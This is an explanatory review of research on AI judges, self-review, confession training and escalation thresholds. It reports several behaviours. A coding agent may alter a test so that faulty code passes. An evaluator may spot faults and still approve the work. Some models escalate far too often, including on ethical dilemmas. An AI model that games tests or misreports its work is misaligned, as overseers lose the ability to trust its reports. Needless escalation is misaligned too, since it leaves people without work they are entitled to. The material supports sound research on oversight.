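Telling a reviewer to look for bugs changes its instructions but keeps the same context and model. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, this cut the share of broken patches given an estimated chance of success of 70% or more from 72% to 45%, though partly because it lowered estimates in general. For GPT, a simpler method worked almost as well. Taking the lower of two estimates, one made before the work and one after, reduced the calibration error to 0.32, compared with 0.30 when the reviewer was told to look for bugs.

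Changing the model can help more, but the result depends on which model judges. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming contest problems and then review each other's solutions and their own. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft in a new call, couldn't run anything, and had to return a final program, which could be the unchanged draft.

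| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

GPT fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so having a model review its own work can help. Claude fixed 26 of those 33 failures. But GPT made Claude's work worse, in one case by replacing a working method with one that failed. The instruction to return a whole program may have encouraged such rewriting.

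The experiment should also have included a second attempt without the draft, as a baseline for the gains. Claude solved 106 problems alone, so it might have reached 104 by ignoring GPT's drafts and solving the problems itself. At least one of its fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading program from reading a solution.

Song tested other models as reviewers of the 30 Korean artifacts. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session, but the difference could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24.0%. Every outside reviewer did better on documents than Claude did under any condition, but Claude in a fresh session did best on code.

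The reviewers found partly different errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude (*p* = 0.006). That pair was among the best of the possible pairings of runs, and other mixed pairs found as few as 67. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from adding a stronger reviewer.

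Training may increase the value of an outside judge. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after they were trained to reason. After the training, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers but became more useful as judges of answers from other model families.

### Judges that can use the product

A judge that runs the actor's code gets evidence that neither model wrote. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built its code reviewer. Earlier reviewers usually saw only the lines that a change added or removed. When the team gave GPT-5 the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, according to people who checked its comments on open-source projects. Training the model specifically for review improved it further. The team added repository access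 and execution together, so the comparison doesn't show how much running the code contributed.

OpenAI's reviewer and its coding agent, Codex, use the same underlying model for different tasks. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex writes alone. Authors alter the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The difference is small, and these figures don't measure the errors the reviewer misses.

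In a test on known bugs, when the team reduced how much the reviewer could reason, its detection rate fell faster for bugs in Codex's code than for bugs in human code. This could mean that a model has more trouble finding its own kind of mistake, but the two sets of bugs may also have differed in difficulty.

In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of a system that builds whole applications. The engineer is Prithvi Rajasekaran, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*. Rajasekaran had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre, especially in visual design, where no test can settle the matter. The system therefore divides the job among three agents:

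- A planner turns a request of a few sentences into a full specification.
- A generator writes the application.
- An evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it on several criteria.

In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time. Before each feature, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One agreement, for a level editor, had 27 criteria. If any of the evaluator's grades fell below the threshold, the generator received a list of faults and tried again.

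Separation alone didn't make the evaluator strict. In early runs it found real problems, decided they were minor, and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs in less obvious places. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grades seemed reasonable. Rajasekaran argues that tuning a separate evaluator is still much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

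Rajasekaran then gave the full system and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked fine, but its game characters didn't respond to the controls. The full system's version was unpolished but playable, and it cost more than 20 times as much.

With Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the feature-by-feature structure and had the evaluator check the application only after the generator had finished a build. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. When the system built a music production program, for example, the evaluator reported that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

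This is one engineer's report, with no controlled comparison. Rajasekaran wrote the system, tuned the evaluator to personal taste and judged the results. The planner had also expanded the game request to 16 features, so the system attempted a much larger program than the single agent did. The evaluator therefore can't account for all of the extra quality and cost. The descriptions of how an evaluator fails are more useful, because they show that a model can detect a fault and still approve the work, a problem that better access to evidence doesn't correct.

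### Rewarding an honest report

Training can also separate the two jobs by giving each its own reward. OpenAI researchers propose this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). After the model answers, they ask it to report whether it followed its instructions. They reward this report, called a confession, only for honesty, and its contents don't affect the reward for the answer.

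Suppose a coding agent alters a test so that its faulty program passes, and earns one point for the pass. An honest confession earns another point and a false one earns nothing, so the agent scores highest by confessing honestly. If it lost the first point by confessing, it would end up with one point either way and would have no reason to be honest. The method depends on a grader that can distinguish honest confessions from false ones.

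The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and found that its confessions became modestly more honest.

In a confession, a model judges the answer it just gave in the same conversation, the setting in which models judge their own work most leniently. Khullar and colleagues therefore group confessions with the monitoring methods that implicitly present the work as the judge's own. A model can also confess only the faults it recognizes. It can report a deliberate shortcut, but if it misunderstood the specification, it will honestly report that it complied.

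### What separation costs

A judge in a fresh context can miss requirements that were stated only in the conversation. Suppose a user mentions early on that a program must still open files from an old version, and the agent later removes the code that opens them. A reviewer who sees only the patch would see a sensible clean-up.

Song's results are weak evidence that reviewers do better without the original request. Withholding it changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed calls count as reviews that found nothing. The experiment was also a poor test of how much the request helps, because a reviewer can spot a contradiction or a wrong fact without it. Anthropic's system writes down the requirements before the work starts and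 gives them to the evaluator.

A reviewer who doesn't know what the developer wanted also raises more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues note that many supposed bugs are really misreadings of the developer's intentions. They judge a comment by its expected value,

$$V = p\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - (1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where *p* is the chance that the comment is right, and the costs are what a real bug would have cost, what a person spends on checking the comment, and the further harm of a false alarm. If a bug would cost $100, checking costs $10 and a false alarm does $20 of harm, a comment is worth making when it has more than a 25% chance of being right. For a trivial bug that would cost $12, the comment needs a chance of about 94%. OpenAI accepts that its reviewer will miss some bugs because developers stop using a reviewer that is often wrong.

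Outside models introduce their own false alarms. In Song's experiment, GPT and Gemini produced 1,995 unmatched findings, and a keyword search classified 187 of them as products of the reviewer's training. Most of these claimed that a feature or tool in the artifact didn't exist, presumably because it wasn't in the reviewer's training data.

Separate judging also takes money and time. The music program took about four hours and $124, including the evaluator's rounds of feedback. For the contest problems, having GPT review its own draft added $0.12 and 29 seconds per problem, and having Claude review it added $0.25 and 74 seconds. GPT's drafts with Claude's reviews solved 104 problems at $0.44 and 112 seconds each. Claude working alone solved 106 at $0.23 and 86 seconds each, so on these problems using Claude as the actor was cheaper than adding it as a judge.

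## The rule for acting or escalating, and how models follow it

How confident a judge must be to act without asking a person depends on what a mistake would cost and what the person's time costs, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the cutoff from those two amounts. An 80% chance of working may be enough for a patch to an internal test page but far too low for a patch to a payment system.

### Deriving the threshold

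Let $c_w$ be the cost of carrying out a wrong action, and $c_\ell$ the cost of escalating, which is mainly the time of the person who takes over. A right action costs nothing. If the model is right with probability *p*, acting costs $(1-p)c_w$ on average, while escalating always costs $c_\ell$. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

A model should act when its chance of being right is above the escalation threshold, and escalate when it is below. The threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from an escalation to the loss from a mistake. If a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Suppose an escalation counts as a loss of 1. An action with a 90% chance of being right then has an average loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the model should act. An action with a 60% chance has an average loss of 1.6, so the model should escalate.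 The threshold is 50% when a mistake is twice as bad as an escalation, and 98% when it is 50 times as bad.

The model has to apply this rule to an estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance of being right when the true chance is 60%. It acts, because the estimate implies an average loss of 0.8, less than the loss of 1 from escalating. The true average loss from acting is 1.6, which is 0.6 more than escalating. Underconfidence can be just as harmful. A model that estimates 70% when the true chance is 90% escalates, for a loss of 1, when acting would have had an average loss of 0.4. But a model that estimates 95% when the true chance is 80% loses nothing from the error, because both figures are above the 75% threshold for acting.

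Even a well-calibrated model can't escalate usefully if it gives every case the same 80% chance of being right. If each mistake carries a penalty of 4 and each escalation a penalty of 1, the model acts in all 100 of 100 cases, and its 20 mistakes add up to a penalty of 80. If it could tell which 20 cases it had got wrong, it could escalate only those, for a total penalty of 20.

The rule assumes that the human reviewer always gets the case right and that every escalation carries the same penalty. But reviewers make mistakes, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each escalation tires the reviewer, so the penalty isn't fixed.

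### Inferring a threshold from a model's choices

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju wanted to know what thresholds models apply when nobody gives them one. They used records of real human decisions and asked models to predict each outcome:

- whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking
- whether a lender would approve a loan application
- whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic
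- which of two films a user would rate more highly

A fifth set, on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a robustness check.

To measure a threshold, the researchers had to control the model's estimate of its own accuracy, so they added a sentence, which they call a signal, to each case. Each signal described a pattern that a simple program had found in the data, for example that lenders approved 91% of applications from people with credit scores above 700. A model that follows this pattern should be right 91% of the time.

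Each case took two turns. In the first, the model gave one sentence of reasoning and a prediction. In the second, it could still see the prediction and decided whether to implement it or escalate. The basic version included no information about costs.

All eight models escalated less when the signal was more accurate. The researchers drew a straight line through each model's escalation rates and called the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% the model's implicit threshold. For example, if a model escalates 90% of cases when the signal is 60% accurate and 30% when it is 90% accurate, its implicit threshold is 80%.

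Each threshold is right only if a mistake is a certain number of times as bad as an escalation. The last column of the table gives that number, calculated from the threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
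| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. Size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5 model.

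Since the prompt didn't specify how much worse a mistake is than an escalation, none of the thresholds below 100% is wrong in itself, but developers can't see them. If a team replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions, its agent would go from treating a mistake as 11 times as bad as an escalation to treating it as about twice as bad. The thresholds are also rough, because several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose, and a straight line fits those rates poorly.

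### What models seem to believe about their accuracy

The researchers used the same data to estimate a model's confidence without asking for it. They removed the signal, measured how often the model escalated, and looked up the signal accuracy at which it had escalated equally often. If the model in the example above escalates 40% of cases without a signal, its self-estimated accuracy is 85%, because its line reaches 40% at a signal accuracy of 85%. If it is right 75% of the time, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

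Models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 (66%) of 304 model-condition pairs. Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 4 Maverick and both Mistral models were overconfident in 75% to 92% of conditions, while GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were underconfident in most. The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, but their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

A model's self-estimate is a poor predictor of how readily it escalates. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, at 97%, but was still among the most cautious models. GPT-5-mini underrated itself in most conditions but had the lowest threshold for acting. A developer who corrects a model's confidence may therefore still have an agent that escalates far too often or too rarely.

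The method assumes that a model treats its own belief and a reported percentage the same way. If the mere presence of a statistic in the prompt changes how willing the model is to act, the self-estimate will be wrong. Estimates are especially uncertain for very cautious models, because their escalation rates change little with accuracy, so a small difference in rate can imply a large difference in belief.

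The six models tested on ethical dilemmas escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, with or without a signal. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take this as proper recognition that such questions are uncertain, but the models may simply have learned to defer on ethical topics. Without the signal, the accuracy of Mixtral's predictions fell from 65.1% to 39.5%, yet its escalation rate also fell slightly, from 96.5% to 93.5%.

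### Telling a model what mistakes cost

The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, and separately let them reason at greater length. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the accuracy for that condition was below 75% and acted when it was above.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
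| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The low scores in the first row aren't surprising, because the models couldn't work out the right threshold, 75%, without the stated costs. In the second row, Qwen had both numbers it needed, the accuracy and the cost ratio, but its decisions hardly improved until it could reason about them. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but it also made Qwen escalate less, which cancelled the benefit.

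GPT-5-mini made some use of the costs even at its lowest reasoning setting, which doesn't turn reasoning off completely. When it was given the costs and reasoned more, it still made the wrong choice in about one case in eight, though the problem takes only one subtraction and one comparison. The reasoning conditions used only 50 cases each, compared with 250 for the others, so those figures are less precise.

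### Teaching the rule

Fine-tuning did much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the signal's accuracy, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1. If the signal is 91% accurate and a mistake costs four times as much as an escalation, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, which is below 1, so the model should act. The training covered hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments, with cost ratios from 2 to 50.

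The trained model made the right decision at least 98% of the time for every set of cases and every wording of the costs. It scored 100% on the film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training. It evidently learned a general procedure, since memorizing the right decision for each kind of case wouldn't have helped with films.

But all of those prompts told the model how accurate it could expect to be. When the researchers removed that number, the model still followed the steps but made up a number of its own, usually between 75% and 85%. Its score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans.

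Even those scores overstate the model's ability. A model that always invents an estimate of 75% to 85% will act at cost ratios of 2 and 4, where the thresholds are 50% and 75%, and escalate at ratios of 8, 10, 20 and 50, where they range from 87.5% to 98%, whatever the case. That is usually right when mistakes are very minor or very serious. At a ratio of 4, where the right decision does depend on the case, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

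So the training taught the model the rule and the arithmetic, but not how to estimate its own chance of success. This is still useful to a developer who can supply a good estimate from elsewhere, such as the agent's success rate on similar tasks. For an unfamiliar problem, such an estimate usually isn't available.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

A model could know how likely it is to be right and fail to use that knowledge when it decides. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by letting models either answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost *λ* points, and abstaining earned nothing. Answering is then worthwhile only if the model's confidence is at least

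$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The same rule applies here. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + *λ* points less, so the confidence threshold for answering is 1 − 1/(1 + *λ*). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 91% for 10 points and 99% for 100.

The models' abstention rates barely changed as the penalty in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 100 points. Their accuracy and stated confidence also stayed about the same, so they kept answering questions when their stated confidence implied they should abstain. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

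The researchers then had a program, instead of the model, decide when to abstain by comparing the model's stated confidence with the threshold. The table shows results, adjusted for the size of the penalty, on the expert exam for penalties of 10 points or more.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the rule applied by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
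| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

All ten models did better this way, but none scored above zero, which a model would get by never answering. The program helped mostly by abstaining more. It still let a model answer whenever its stated confidence was above the threshold, even if that confidence was far too high. Moving the decision outside the model fixes a failure to apply the rule, but the program still relies entirely on the model's confidence estimate.

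Other evidence shows that confidence does affect what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded the probability it gave its answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. After calibration, the earlier probability predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

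To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's internal activity while it was answering. They measured how this activity differed between questions where the model was confident and questions where it was unsure, then used the difference to push it toward high or low confidence. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions after the strongest push toward low confidence and on 7.0% after the strongest push toward high confidence.

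GPT-4o used its confidence to decide when to abstain, but it did so poorly. With the option to abstain, its right answers fell from 637 to 300 per 1,000 questions, and its wrong answers fell from 363 to 134. It gave up more than half of its right answers to avoid about 63% of its wrong ones, and the accuracy of the answers it did give rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so abstaining whenever that confidence fell below a strict cutoff would probably have worked much better. Instead, GPT-4o became gradually more likely to abstain as its confidence fell, and it sometimes answered when unsure and abstained when confident.

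Kumaran and colleagues show that models abstain more when they are less confident. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that models don't adjust how confident they need to be to answer when the penalty changes. Models may be better at following a stated threshold than at working one out from penalties. GPT-4o did respond when Kumaran and colleagues told it to abstain below a given confidence level.

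The wording of the instruction still mattered a great deal. The one that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, 13 of which made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They kept the one that worked best. An implicit threshold therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and the figures that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured could shift if a developer phrased the choice differently.

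### Deciding in a separate call

In the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the model's own prediction was always in its context when it decided whether to escalate. They ran no condition that hid the prediction or moved the decision to a new conversation. Choice-supportive bias could have made the models more likely to act, which would lower their implicit thresholds. The bias should affect the self-estimates less, because the prediction was present both with and without the signal, so much of the effect would cancel out.

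A direct test would have the same model make the same decision in the reply that contains its answer, in a later turn, and in a fresh context. In the closest experiment, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), Wu, Tam and colleagues compared using one call with using several. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google multiple-choice questions. Right answers earned points, wrong answers lost points, and refusals scored zero. In the first version, a single call received the scoring rules and did the whole task. In the second, a single call was told to answer, estimate its confidence and weigh the expected points, in that order. In the third, a separate call handled each of these steps and passed its output to the next.

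The table shows average scores when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, which makes the threshold 89%. A perfect score is 1, and refusing every question scores 0.

| Method | Medical exam | Broad exam | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| One call, with the scoring rules | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| One call, with the three steps spelled out | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
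| Separate calls | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Spelling out the steps within one call barely improved scores, but putting them in separate calls helped a lot. This was true of reasoning models too. On the science questions, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from −1.41 to −0.23 and o3-mini's from −1.74 to −0.52. But on two of the three exams, models using separate calls scored worse on average than a model that refused every question.

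The improvement may have little to do with bias toward a visible answer. Wu and colleagues found that models calculated expected points far more often when a call included no other task. The models could clearly do the calculation, since they refused a pure gamble with nothing to win and something to lose 93% to 99% of the time. When the same payoffs came with real exam questions, they refused only 6% to 42% of the time. Combining the decision with a hard question seems to make models less likely to do the calculation.

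One comparison gave the call that estimated confidence either the answer's letter alone or the letter with the reasoning behind it. On the broad exam, the models' confidence was better calibrated when they saw only the letter, and the input that gave better calibration led to a higher final score in 10 of 12 cases. A persuasive explanation apparently raises confidence more than it should, and a plausible patch may have the same effect on a reviewer.

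When the penalty for mistakes was small, models using separate calls scored slightly lower than a model that always answered. If a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, even a random guess would gain points on average, but these models still refused some questions. Wu and colleagues suggest removing the option to refuse in such cases. Their experiment measured refusal on exam questions by models from 2024 and early 2025, so it is only indirect evidence about how current agents hand over work.

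### Setting the threshold from data

If a model's confidence is unreliable, a developer can choose the threshold for escalating by checking past cases instead of trusting the percentage. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work on optical character recognition. In selective prediction, a program answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Learning to defer also takes into account who will receive the case, and trains the predictor and the deferral rule together. If a model has a 70% chance of being right and the available expert only 60%, a good deferral rule leaves the case with the model, even though the model is unsure.

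Fanconi and van der Schaar apply this to a chain from a small model to a larger one and then to a person. They calibrate the models' confidence on 100 examples and keep adjusting the thresholds as people's answers come in. But the system learns the right answer only for cases it sends to a person, so it gets no correction when it confidently accepts a wrong answer. Those are the most important errors for escalation to catch.

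Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, use past cases to decide whether an agent is fit for a particular job. They calculate the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together as

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

where *c* is the share of cases the agent handles alone, *a* is its accuracy on those cases, and $a_h$ is the accuracy of human review. If an agent handles 70% of cases alone and gets 85% of them right, and reviewers get 95% of the rest right, the combined reliability is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 88%.

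They choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it unchanged on another, because a threshold chosen for its good results on one set will usually do a little worse on the next. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval reaches the target.

In a trial with 750 audits of patient records, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, so an ordinary leaderboard would show them as tied. But to reach a 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 29.6%. With GPT-5.4, clinicians would therefore have to check about 96 more cases per 1,000 audits. Cases were chosen for review based on each model's stated confidence, so the difference presumably comes from how well that confidence distinguished the model's mistakes from its correct answers.

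### A threshold with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose a threshold in a way that gives a statistical guarantee. Their judge compares two pieces of text and says which is better, and the aim is to agree with most human annotators. A developer picks a tolerated rate of disagreement, *α*, and a tolerated chance that the method fails, *δ*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the accepted judgments will then satisfy

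$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1-\alpha$$

where *λ* is now the confidence threshold.

The method needs examples that people have already labeled. It starts with a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts the disagreements among the examples that meet it. It uses this count to calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. If the limit is within *α*, the method lowers the threshold and repeats the test. It stops when the limit exceeds *α* and keeps the previous threshold.

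Suppose *α* and *δ* are both 10%, and 100 examples pass a threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on five of them, the upper limit on the true disagreement rate is about 9.1%, so the threshold is acceptable. If it disagrees on seven, the limit is about 11.5% and the threshold fails, even though the observed rate is 7%. The margin between the observed rate and the limit reduces the risk of accepting a threshold because the sample happened to contain few disagreements.

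Jung and colleagues tested the method on judgments of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and 500 labeled examples. They repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Judgments accepted | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepted at 90% confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold fitted without a safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
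| Their method, with three models | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The method in the second row treats a model's confidence as the probability that its judgment is correct. It accepts nearly all the judgments and misses the target more than half the time. The third row uses labeled examples but keeps whichever threshold looks just good enough on them, so it fails about half the time. The full method accepts slightly fewer judgments and nearly always meets the target. It also costs less than using GPT-4 throughout, because it tries two cheaper models first and escalates to GPT-4 only when they aren't confident enough.

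The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence that ranks cases reasonably well, but with a poor measure the judge accepts few cases. Asking GPT-4 for its confidence as a percentage gave an AUROC of only 0.55 on one set of chatbot answers. Prompting it five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaging the results raised the AUROC to 0.72 and cut the calibration error from about 0.22 to 0.10. Examples with random labels gave an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.11, so most of the gain came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating real people.

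The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labeled ones, so a developer who changes the actor or gives it a new kind of task needs new labels. The risk of disagreement must also rise fairly steadily as confidence falls. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that real confidence scores may break this assumption and trains a separate confidence estimator to reduce the problem.

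The guarantee also covers the accepted cases as a group, so meeting it doesn't necessarily minimize cost. Suppose half of the accepted judgments have a 99% chance of being right and the other half 81%. The average is 90%, so the group meets a 90% target. But if a mistake costs ten times as much as an escalation, the cost rule applies a 90% threshold to each judgment and would send the entire second half to a person.

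### Escalating before the work is finished

The methods so far wait for a finished answer. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, has a small model hand over to a larger one partway through if it seems likely to fail. The helper is a model here, but the same reasoning applies to a person, and Shaikh allows for the helper's mistakes. If the helper is right with probability *q*, escalating costs $c_\ell + (1-q)c_w$, and the threshold at the end of the work becomes

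$$q - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

Suppose a mistake is four times as bad as asking for help. If the helper is always right, the model should act alone when its chance of being right is above 75%. If the helper is right only 90% of the time, that threshold falls to 65% because asking is less useful.

The system, which Shaikh calls Bayesian self-escalation, updates its estimate of the chance of success as the model writes. It uses signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. It has already learned from past attempts how often each signal appears in successes and in failures. Suppose the chance of success starts at 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the next signal is twice as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, the odds halve to 0.75 to 1, and the chance of success falls to 43%.

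When a model falls below the final threshold, it is sometimes better to wait before escalating, because a few more words may settle the doubt. In a simulation, a rule that ignored the value of waiting escalated 68% of the tasks and got 93.4% of the final answers right. A rule that accounted for it escalated 40% and got 96.0% right.

Shaikh also proves a limit on the loss that bad estimates can add. At the threshold where acting and escalating have equal expected loss, the average added loss is at most $c_w$ times the average gap between the estimated and true chance of success. For the model that estimated an 80% chance when the true chance was 60%, the limit is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the actual added loss was 0.6. Shaikh describes this as a result about calibration, but the limit also depends on discrimination because the gap is measured case by case. A model that estimates the average success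 rate for every case is calibrated but can still have a large gap.

Confident errors do the most damage. When Shaikh made 30% of failing attempts in the simulation produce the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A developer who saw only the escalation rate might think the agent had improved.

Shaikh then tried a simpler version with a fixed threshold on 257 programming tasks, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the larger one 80.9%. The estimate of success was no better than chance at the start of the answer (AUROC 0.51) and improved to 0.76 by the end, so a decision to hand over early relies on a less reliable estimate.

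With a threshold of 50%, the system escalated 37% of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through. It solved 74.7% of all tasks and generated about as many tokens as the small model working alone, because it abandoned so many failing attempts. That comparison counts tokens from both models equally, although the larger model needs several times as much computation per token. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks the small one got wrong, so even perfect escalation would have solved only 83.3%.

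## Asking at the right moment, and what the human catches

An agent may hand a decision to a person because it might be wrong, or because it lacks something that only a person can supply. Suppose an agent is writing a patch for a login service. It may doubt that the patch works, and a reviewer could settle this by running tests. The agent may also have to choose how long users can stay idle before the service logs them out. If nobody has written that number down, checking won't reveal it, even if the checker is a fresh context or another company's model.

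The rule for acting or escalating covers both cases, because *p* can be the chance of guessing the missing number correctly. If twenty values are equally plausible, *p* is 5%, and asking is worthwhile once a mistake would be slightly worse than interrupting someone with a question. The hard part for the model is noticing that it is guessing the number.

### Tasks with missing information

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when essential information in a task is missing or unclear. The researchers took 150 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models answer questions by writing database queries. They chose tasks that top models could usually solve, and annotators then removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each. Some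 of these gaps, which the paper calls blockers, are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick. Others are ambiguous requests or contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

A blocker must be information the agent can't guess or look up, so a common default such as three retries doesn't qualify. The agent can get this information only by calling a tool named ask_human. Another language model compares the question with the list of blockers and returns the answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise the agent receives "irrelevant question".

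Most blockers become visible only after the work has started. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent told to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the blockers.

The benchmark scores questions by Ask-F1, which applies the F1 score from Song's review experiment to asking. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers the agent asks about. Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks 50 questions and covers four blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asks only one question, which targets a blocker, has 100% precision but 20% recall, so its Ask-F1 is 33%. An agent that covers four blockers with five questions scores 80%.

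The table shows the results for four models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Task and model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
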